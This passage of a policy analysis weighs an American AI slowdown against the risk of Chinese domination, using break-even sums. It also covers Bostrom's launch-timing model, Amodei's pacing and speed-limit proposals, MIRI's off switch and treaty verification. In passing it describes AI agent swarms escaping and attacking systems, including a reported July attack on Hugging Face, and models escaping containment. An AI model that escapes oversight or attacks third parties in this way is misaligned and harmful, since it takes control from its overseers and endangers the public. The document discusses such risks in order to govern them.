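The total counts slightly against the slowdown, by the equivalent of adding 0.3 points to the risk of extinction. It would favour the slowdown if both kinds of dictatorship scored below 45 instead of 60. Using the end of every range most favourable to the slowdown gives −327, and using the least favourable gives +542. So the estimates don't show whether a twelve-month slowdown by American developers alone would do more good than harm.

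The table leaves out the benefits that a slowdown delays and the lesser harms of a lost lead, such as greater Chinese influence. These harms could matter, because China finishes ahead in 70 cases out of 100, and they would follow in about 68 of those. If they score only 1 on the scale, they add 68 to the total. But if the scale counts only the lives of people alive today, one point equals 80 million deaths, and a narrow Chinese lead that the United States might soon reverse is hardly that bad.

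### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever built it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises their proposal as a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has helped make the transition safe.

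On these assumptions, who wins the race hardly matters. If China would keep control of a superintelligence only 2 percent of the time, the estimated probability of rival domination is close to zero.

But if disaster is nearly certain because alignment is so hard that another year of safety work would achieve almost nothing, the twelve-month slowdown only postpones it. This view therefore supports a worldwide halt much more strongly than it supports the slowdown.

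Suppose a halt cut the chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century from 90 percent to 40 percent. If superintelligence is 98 percent likely to kill everyone, the risk of extinction falls by 49 points. By an earlier estimate, an open-ended halt has about a 3 percent chance of producing a lasting oppressive regime. Even if that regime scored 160 for badness, against 100 for extinction, the expected harm would be 480, compared with an expected benefit of 4,900. But if superintelligence were only 10 percent likely to kill everyone, the benefit would be 500, only slightly more than the harm. The case for the halt would then depend on how bad the regime would be and how much the world would lose by waiting. It also depends on the chance that the halt would hold, for which Bostrom's summary gives no figure.

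### Advocates of American primacy

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treated a Chinese victory as the worst possible outcome, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Singapore's Business Times. President Trump rated the danger of misaligned AI as low, saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating it, according to Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*.

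Taken literally, Bessent's remark implies that domination is about as bad as extinction. The right side of the break-even condition is then 1, so to be worthwhile, a slowdown must lower the risk of losing control by more than it raises the risk of domination. The twelve-month slowdown doesn't do this under the central estimates, so an advocate of primacy can accept a 10 percent risk of losing control and still oppose it.

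Bessent doesn't say how likely China is to "pull away", which would be a much bigger event than China being two months ahead at the end of a slowdown. At the low end of the earlier range, a slowdown raises the risk of domination by only 0.4 percentage points. Slowing down would then be the better choice under the central estimate for loss of control, even if domination were as bad as extinction. Bessent would need to share Trump's view that the danger of misalignment is small to justify racing.

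In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic gives a milder reason for primacy, which is that the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. Losing that influence is much more likely than permanent domination and much less bad, so it belongs with the lesser harms. An assessor who defends primacy for this reason can't also claim that the loss would be as bad as Bessent says.

### Amodei's reasoning in September 2026

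Amodei considers both dangers grave. In a ChinaTalk interview in early 2025, he called the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". In January 2026 he wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September he had concluded that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He therefore asked for a slower pace, and argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk".

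Amodei would address the conflict between the two dangers by limiting the slowdown. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he says that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei considers this grave because Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

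These reasons belong in different rows. Carelessness adds to the risk of losing control and could erase the benefit of a long slowdown. On the earlier estimates, China finishes the twelve months ahead 70 percent of the time, and its lead grows into a wide gap in a fifth of those cases, or 14 percent overall. If Chinese developers would lose control ten percentage points more often than American ones in that 14 percent of cases, the risk of losing control rises by 1.4 points, more than the 0.9 points the extra time removes. The twelve-month slowdown would then be the worse choice even if Chinese domination were harmless.

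A slowdown shorter than the lead does much better. By the same formulas, three months would lower the risk of losing control by about 0.3 points. The United States would still be ahead even if it started with a lead of only four months, so the risk of domination would hardly rise. With the severities used above, that risk would have to rise by more than half a point to cancel the gain. The calculation therefore gives Amodei's rule good support, provided that the lead is known. But the danger starts before the lead reaches zero. A country that is one month ahead has less room for bad luck or stolen models than one that is seven months ahead, so a sensible slowdown would stop well short of using the whole lead.

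Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. The quoted passage mostly avoids this problem because it covers both possibilities, that China loses control of its AI or keeps it. Bauschard's other criticism is stronger. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, whether it could use them at scale before others developed countermeasures, and whether its lead would survive the next model release. Amodei doesn't answer these questions in the passage.

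Bauschard also cites a warning from FP Analytics, *Foreign Policy* magazine's research division, that Beijing might act against Taiwan or American AI projects if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. The passage on China does not cover this risk, so the row for war has to come from elsewhere.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. This is the right way to think about the test, which measures what a choice changes. But he doesn't estimate how far careful development would lower the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but barely argues for it. Amodei says his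 company would stop building AI if he stopped believing safe AI was possible. In the test, safe AI being impossible would mean a much higher risk of losing control whoever leads, which is the assumption Yudkowsky and Soares start from.

### Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that racing increases the risks of war, losing control of AI, and being overtaken by a rival. If they are right about all three, restraint lowers every risk, so nobody needs to compare their severities.

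Rendall and colleagues add a danger of war that the earlier estimates left out. They warn that a race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that was losing ground might let AI make launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system shows that governments have considered automating them before. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each go to war expecting to win. These dangers come from fast military adoption as well as from one country gaining a lead, so the earlier central estimate of no change in the risk of war may slightly understate the case for restraint.

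The claim about being overtaken is the weakest of the three. That the United States might lose a race does not show that restraint makes a Chinese victory less likely. For that, racing would have to provoke China into a much greater effort than it would otherwise make. Their warning that American talk of a race could provoke one supports this, but it is a stronger argument against an all-out race than against keeping the present pace, which is what the running example compares with a slowdown.

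### The positions side by side

The table translates each position into numbers for a slowdown by American developers alone. None of the figures comes from the people named. An asterisk marks an input that the statements discussed above don't describe even in words.

| Position | Change in loss of control | Change in rival domination | Severity of domination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, twelve months | −0.5* | 0 | 60* | −50 |
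| American primacy, twelve months | −0.2 | +2* | 100 | +180 |
| Amodei, twelve months | −1 | +2* | 80 | +60 |
| Amodei, three months | −0.3 | 0 | 80 | −30 |
| Rendall and colleagues, twelve months | −1 | −0.5 | 60* | −130 |

Much of the disagreement is about the second column, the change in rival domination. The asterisks also matter most there, because advocates of primacy and Amodei both say that a Chinese lead would be terrible without saying how likely it would be to lead to domination.

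### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The sums above leave out the lives lost while people wait for AI's benefits. Bostrom's paper addresses those losses from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

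His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

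(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or if *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the average person would have 60 left, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

A 97 percent risk is acceptable here partly because, in the model, a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this in a later version by including a measure of risk aversion from health economics. Applying his usual value (0.26) to the simplest model lowers the acceptable risk only to about 93 percent. Someone who dislikes such gambles more would accept less risk.

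The choice between now and never is also unrealistic, so the next version asks how long to wait. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and let safety work reduce that risk at a steady rate *r*. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work halves it every year, the best wait is about 2.6 years. If it starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years. If it starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is best, because more people would die waiting than the safety work would save.

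The formula also shows how fast safety work has to go for any waiting to be worthwhile.

| Risk if launched today | Yearly cut needed if people then live 1,400 years | Yearly cut needed if they live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 13% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 20% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | None |

An earlier estimate was that a full extra year of waiting removes about a tenth of the risk if dangerous systems are two years away. If the total risk is 10 percent and superintelligence would give people 1,400 years of life, that reduction doesn't justify the wait, even without any danger from China. It does if superintelligence would give them only 20 extra years, or if the total risk is 20 percent. An assessor who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer wait, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a delay would harm them comparatively little. Bostrom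 leaves that view for later work.

### What the extensions change

Bostrom adds that waiting becomes more attractive if people care less about the distant future, because the extra centuries are then worth less to them. If life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, waiting usually becomes less attractive. Giving priority to the worst off also generally shortens the optimal delay, since the old and the sick may not survive a long one and so gain most from an early launch.

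Medical progress could justify a much longer delay. If people expected treatments for ageing without superintelligence, they could wait decades for safer AI and still be alive to benefit. Bostrom acknowledges this but doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, although his case for speed depends on it.

The extension that matters most for a slowdown divides the wait into time before AGI exists and time after. Once researchers have AGI, they can test it directly instead of studying only weaker systems, and they can use it to help with safety work. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the running example, the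 delay comes before AGI, when he thinks a year achieves less.

His final model makes the wait depend on tests. The developers start out unsure whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. They launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. Such a policy is better than fixing a twelve-month wait in advance, if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

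### What the timing model omits about rivals

In all these models, one decision-maker chooses the launch date and nobody else can launch first. The only disaster a launch can cause is AI killing people. A successful launch counts the same whether a democracy or a dictatorship controls the AI, so 1,400 years of life under a totalitarian regime count as a success. An assessor could correct this by giving those years a low or negative quality.

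If China carried on during an American slowdown, its AI could deliver cures too, so the delay would cause fewer deaths. But the safety work would have to make up for the added risk of domination. In the running example, that risk rises by 2.1 points at a severity of 60, which is as bad as about 1.3 points of extinction risk. With a total risk of 10 percent and lives of 1,400 years, a year's delay would then have to cut extinction risk by roughly 3.3 points instead of 2.

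Bostrom discusses rivals but leaves them out of his equations. He warns that a pause could move work to less careful countries, push it into secret military projects or strengthen the rivalry between governments. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. This position is close to Amodei's rule. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks they might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, so the 97 percent figure is not by itself an argument against a slowdown.

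### Common errors in the sum

Many assessments compare the total risks instead of how much a slowdown would change each one. In the first example above, the total risks without a slowdown are 10 percent for loss of control and 2 percent for domination, which makes restraint look like the obvious choice. But a slowdown would change those risks by 3 points and 4 points respectively, so the two options are close.

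Counting one catastrophe twice can reverse a close result. Suppose the 4-point rise in that example is the added chance that China builds AGI first, and that China would lose control of it 30 percent of the time. Then 1.2 of the 4 points belong under loss of control. If the original 3-point fall in loss-of-control risk left them out, the real fall is 1.8 points and the rise in domination risk is 2.8. With severities of 100 and 60, the total is −180 + 168 = −12, which slightly favors restraint. An assessor who adds the 1.2 points to loss of control but forgets to subtract them from domination gets −180 + 240 = +60, which favors racing ahead.

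It is also a mistake to treat China's behavior as fixed. The calculation should compare how China would act if the United States slowed down with how it would act if the United States raced. If American racing provoked a larger Chinese effort, the risk of domination without a slowdown might be 4 percent instead of 2. A slowdown that left the risk at 6 percent would then add only 2 percentage points, not 4.

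Supporters of pacing can make the same mistake about chip controls. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies the game by Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's essay and places it in Subversion, where the leader pauses and the follower races. It argues that China would stop racing if it feared catastrophe more, but not if its chips were taken away. The formulas described earlier support this. With the winner taking everything and *σ* at 0.1, a follower that is far behind keeps racing until it thinks losing control is about 4.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, however long the leader's advantage. Amodei could reply that a follower with few chips is unlikely to win, so its racing matters less. But The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) also quotes him saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and the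 foreign ministry's reply suggests that chip controls would make such cooperation harder to get.

False precision is the easiest error to make, because multiplying rough guesses produces exact-looking numbers. The central total of +30 for the twelve-month slowdown is an example. Across the ranges for its two main inputs, *m*/*d* could be anywhere from 0.1/8, or about 0.01, to 3/0.4, or 7.5. The slowdown could therefore be worthwhile even if domination were seven times as bad as extinction, or a mistake even if domination were only a fiftieth as bad. Decimals in the total help with checking the arithmetic, but an assessor should report the range and identify which input would reverse the answer.

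## Looking for measures that lower both risks

In the calculations so far, restraint lowers the risk of losing control of AI but raises the risk of Chinese domination. If a measure lowers one risk without raising the other, nobody has to weigh the two against each other. Opponents could still call the measure weak or expensive, but they could no longer object that restraint might also end in catastrophe.

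Such a measure has a positive *m* and a *d* of zero or less in the break-even formula. It should also not raise the risks of war or dictatorship. An assessor should assume that China does nothing in return, unless the measure gives China a reason to act or lets outsiders check that China has acted.

A small measure that passes this test can be better than a big one that doesn't. For example, with extinction set at 100, a measure that cuts the risk of losing control by 0.2 percentage points and changes nothing else scores −20. The central total for the twelve-month slowdown was +30, and lower scores are better.

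Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, look for "low-regret" policies, which have little downside if the risks of automated AI research prove overblown. An assessor should also require that a policy have little downside if the danger from China proves real. Developing the tools for a slowdown without yet using them meets both conditions. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked for such tools in an open letter in July 2026.

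### Evaluators inside the companies

In the first step of Amodei's September plan, each frontier company would let outside evaluators, such as METR, work on its premises. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished models. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* reports that the evaluators would get a desk, a pass, a company laptop and the tools that the company's own risk teams use.

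Giving outside evaluators access comes close to meeting the test of lowering both risks. Evaluators hardly slow a company down, and they are useful whatever China does. They could also look for the secret loyalties that might help an executive seize power. The main danger is that each outsider with access is one more person foreign spies could recruit.

It is less certain how much the evaluators would achieve. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but The New Indian Express objects that bank examiners work for the supervisor, while these evaluators would work under contract to the company they evaluate. The newspaper also says the company keeps a "narrow" power to redact their findings, though CzechCrunch reports that the company can't interfere with what they publish. Anthropic did redact a METR study of its research that autumn, and some critics blamed the redactions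 for the study's lack of rigour. Mowshowitz says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

These objections are reasons to lower *m* but not to raise *d*. Weak evaluation is mostly a missed opportunity, unless it convinces people that a dangerous model is safe.

### Checkpoints among democracies

The second step is an agreement on safety and pace among companies in democratic countries. CzechCrunch describes checkpoints tied to a model's capabilities. For example, once a model could escape from ordinary containment, the company would need a certificate before going further. Because an agreement among competitors could look like a cartel, Amodei wants the American government to sponsor it and exempt it from antitrust law.

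A checkpoint that applies only once models reach a certain level of danger causes little delay if they never reach it, so most of the delay comes when safety work is most urgent. But Chinese developers wouldn't have to stop at the checkpoint, so the delay must still be clearly shorter than the American lead.

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) points out that the industry hasn't yet agreed what "paced" development means. It could refer to capability thresholds, the amount of computing power, or how a company divides its resources between serving customers and building new models. Leicht warns that if even one major developer stays out, almost as much risk remains.

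Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. According to Fortune (2026), companies want to avoid slowing down alone, so they want government-backed rules under which everyone slows down at the same time and somebody can verify it.

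### The November principles and the speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI. In its full form, a model builds its successor without human involvement.

The first three elements pass the test for the same reasons the voluntary evaluators do. Mowshowitz supports them but doubts they would constrain companies much. He thinks companies could easily game a legal duty to assess risks, and says Anthropic already has one safety framework that it wrote to comply with a California law and a separate policy that it actually follows.

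The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model can help develop later ones. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now imposes a 14-day wait on newly trained models that advance the frontier, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it keeps AI development from speeding up before people have studied the new model.

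To estimate how much the wait would slow a company, suppose it trains a new model every 180 days and uses the previous one for research during a 90-day wait. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, the company loses about 8 percent of its progress, or one month a year. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the company loses 25 percent, or three months a year. So the rule restrains companies most when self-improvement is fastest, as it should, but that is also when an unrestrained rival could gain most. Even if China did not slow down at all, a seven-month American lead would last about two years at a loss of three months a year.

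Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. This objection is fair against an agency that can extend the wait indefinitely, but it applies less to a fixed wait, which ends without anyone's permission. Le Pogam also thinks the rules would protect companies that can afford large legal teams. Part of Amodei's reply is that federal law should be a minimum, with states free to go further and companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

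David Sacks argues that liability alone is enough. The New Indian Express answers that the agents in the July attack harmed a third party, not OpenAI's customers, so customers leaving a careless company would not have prevented the attack. Courts can make the company pay damages, but only after the harm is done, and if humanity were extinct, no one would be left to collect them.

### Four levels of agreement with China

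The third step, agreement with China, has four increasingly ambitious levels. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause.

The lowest level passes the test easily. A government that broke the ban would gain a weapon that might kill its own people, but it would not gain control of the world. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, reports that Amodei thinks the two countries could probably sign such a treaty. The treaty would do little about misaligned AI, however, because it mainly protects against misuse.

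A joint speed limit or pause would do far more. If the United States and China both kept to it, *m* would be large and *d* about zero. If China cheated without anyone noticing, *d* could be larger than if the United States slowed down alone, because American officials would see no reason to speed up again. At these levels, an agreement passes the test only if each side can catch the other cheating in time.

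Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant country. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from concern about China and how much from AI's benefits and his confidence that people can build it safely.

### Slowing down while widening the lead

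Critics say Amodei's plan to slow down while widening the American lead provokes the Chinese government, whose consent he needs. Shultz accuses him of inflaming tensions with the country America most needs to work with on AI safety. The New Indian Express counts three paragraphs on chips in the September essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. He admits the study concerned the public, not political leaders.

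The reply is that a longer lead provides extra time without requiring anyone's consent. By the earlier estimates, closing the gaps in chip controls adds up to 2.8 months to the lead, and using about three months of lead lowers the risk of losing control by 0.3 percentage points. A joint slowdown of twelve months would lower it by about one point, so the controls would increase the risk overall if they reduced the chance of such a deal by more than 30 points. That chance is probably below 30 percent today and so cannot fall that far, which favours the controls. But under the same model, a joint slowdown of five years would lower the risk by about 3.2 points, and the controls would then lose their advantage if they reduced the chance of a deal by only nine points.

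This comparison leaves out the controls' effect on the risk of Chinese domination, which is another reason to keep them. It also assumes that the United States would use the extra lead for safety work.

Washington could also offer to relax the controls as part of a deal. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so America should use the threat of throttling to secure restraint from both sides. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) instead recommends keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest and aiming only for each side to understand what the other fears and how it is responding. That aim is easier to achieve, but it gives Beijing no new reason to slow down.

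Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies have limited computing power and expect runaway self-improvement to be a long way off, a view that policymakers seem to share. If so, chip controls have the side effect of making the danger look remote, because they slow Chinese progress. Singer thinks Beijing's position could change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In one sign of interest, the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the research group Concordia AI.

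### MIRI's off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to prepare for a complete stop. In a 2025 paper, its governance team compared four responses to advanced AI: an American national project to win the race, light regulation, mutual threats of sabotage, and an "off switch" that would probably lead to a halt. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* concludes that only the off switch avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

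The off switch is the equipment, law and institutions that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects and verify that none continued elsewhere. Its three main parts would have governments monitor advanced chips and restrict their use, limit the publication of methods that make superintelligence much cheaper to build, and steer leading researchers towards safer work. MIRI wants to start building it now because the work could take years and governments can agree to it before they agree that a halt is necessary.

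A "warning shot", a disaster that convinces governments that something much worse is close, might lead them to declare a short pause and use it to prepare a long moratorium. Narrow AI for medicine and biology could continue during the moratorium. MIRI allows for the United States to pause alone at first, if it is confident that other countries' AI is not yet dangerous and uses its pause as leverage for a global one. MIRI also says governments might act without waiting for a warning shot, since none may come.

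The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that a warning shot may not reliably trigger a pause. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot, but President Trump still rejected a slowdown. An agreement would work better if it specified in advance which events trigger a pause.

Building the switch passes the test more clearly than using it does. Registering chips and training inspectors doesn't slow anyone down. But inspections could expose secrets, and a government that controlled the switch could abuse it. MIRI thinks the risk of an oppressive outcome is relatively low if countries build the switch together, and higher if one country has already won the race. A halt lowers the risk of losing control of AI much more than building the switch does, but only if the important countries join.

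MIRI says an agreement must settle how to handle violations, but its summary doesn't cover what members should do about a state that refuses to join. Members could probably stop a small country by refusing to sell it advanced chips. China, however, could use its existing chips and make more in its own factories, so an embargo would only slow it, and it would keep advancing while members had halted. If the United States refused, nobody could enforce a global halt. The remaining options, sabotage and military strikes, both risk war. A halt should therefore take effect only after both China and the United States have joined.

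### What inspectors can count

*AI race needs a brake pedal*, a 2026 article in The Korea Times, says the United States holds about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover about 90 percent of it. Inspectors can count advanced chips and check large sites and their electricity use.

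MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors would track chips to check compliance. Verification is central to the draft because the parties don't trust each other.

Some cheating would go unnoticed. A secret project with a twentieth of the leading company's computing power would be about 14 months behind, according to the earlier formula. Inspectors would have roughly that long to find it before it passed the level at which everyone else had stopped. They would have less time if the project started from a copy of one of the best existing models, and more if the halt slowed the spread of better methods.

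The rate of self-improvement is much harder to observe, because outsiders can't see what a data centre is computing. The New Indian Express compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles. Those limits were easier to check because satellites could count missile silos.

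Even people inside an AI company struggle to measure how fast it is progressing. After Anthropic gave METR extensive access, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics found the evidence thin and that others attributed the speedup to Anthropic's spending on computing power. Under a treaty that capped the rate of progress, disputes like this would become accusations of cheating.

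With a 90-day waiting period, inspectors with access to a company's logs could check whether a new model had done any research during that time, without having to measure how much it helped. But the parties would have to define "new", or a company could avoid the wait by continuing to train an old model. The Chinese and American governments would also have to admit foreign inspectors to their most secret laboratories, which neither has offered to do.

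Governments could follow the 1963 treaty and first limit only what others can already observe, such as the size of training runs. After that treaty, the superpowers moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons. A limit on large training runs would similarly push developers towards smaller clusters, but governments could use the years it gained to improve verification, which Singer calls a "nascent" science.

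### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Washington and Beijing agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. Official talks on AI safety then lapsed until 2026. After President Trump met President Xi in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

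The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the two sides need to define which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. In Shenzhen, Trump also said the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of AI.

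These agreements pass the test, since neither country gives up any of its position in AI. The incident channel could prevent an accidental war. If a swarm of American agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. The Shenzhen understanding could also help, but outsiders can't tell whether an officer makes a decision or just approves a machine's output. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI, so they do very little about loss of control.

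GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* is more hopeful, arguing that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance also began with narrow, practical steps and grew. The next steps for AI could be a shared threshold for computing power, tests before release and a duty to report incidents.

### How much each measure depends on trust

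The measures below are ordered from least to most dependent on trust in the rival government. A measure depends heavily on trust if the rival could break it unnoticed and would gain a great deal by doing so. The order is a judgement, and better inspection would change it.

| Measure | What the rival could do | How others would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, audits and tests in American companies | Nothing, because the rival has no part in them | Not needed |
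| American waiting period or short slowdown | Catch up openly | Public tests of models |
| Incident channel | Stay silent or lie about an incident | The victim often sees the attack |
| Jointly built off switch | Leave some chips off the register | Factory records and site inspections |
| Ban on AI-assisted biological weapons | Run a secret programme | Difficult, but cheating would not bring domination |
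| Human control of military decisions | Let machines decide in practice | Almost impossible before a war |
| Joint limit on large training runs | Train on hidden chips | Counting chips, power and large sites |
| Worldwide halt | Run a secret project while everyone else stands still | The same, but less reliable as methods improve |
| Joint speed limit on self-improvement | Automate research in secret | Only inspectors inside laboratories could tell |

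The first two measures don't require Americans to trust China, but they require them to trust their own companies and regulators. The second also requires a good estimate of the lead. A joint speed limit would rank higher in the table if both countries admitted inspectors to their laboratories, and a worldwide halt would rank higher if chip tracking began before more countries learned to make advanced chips.
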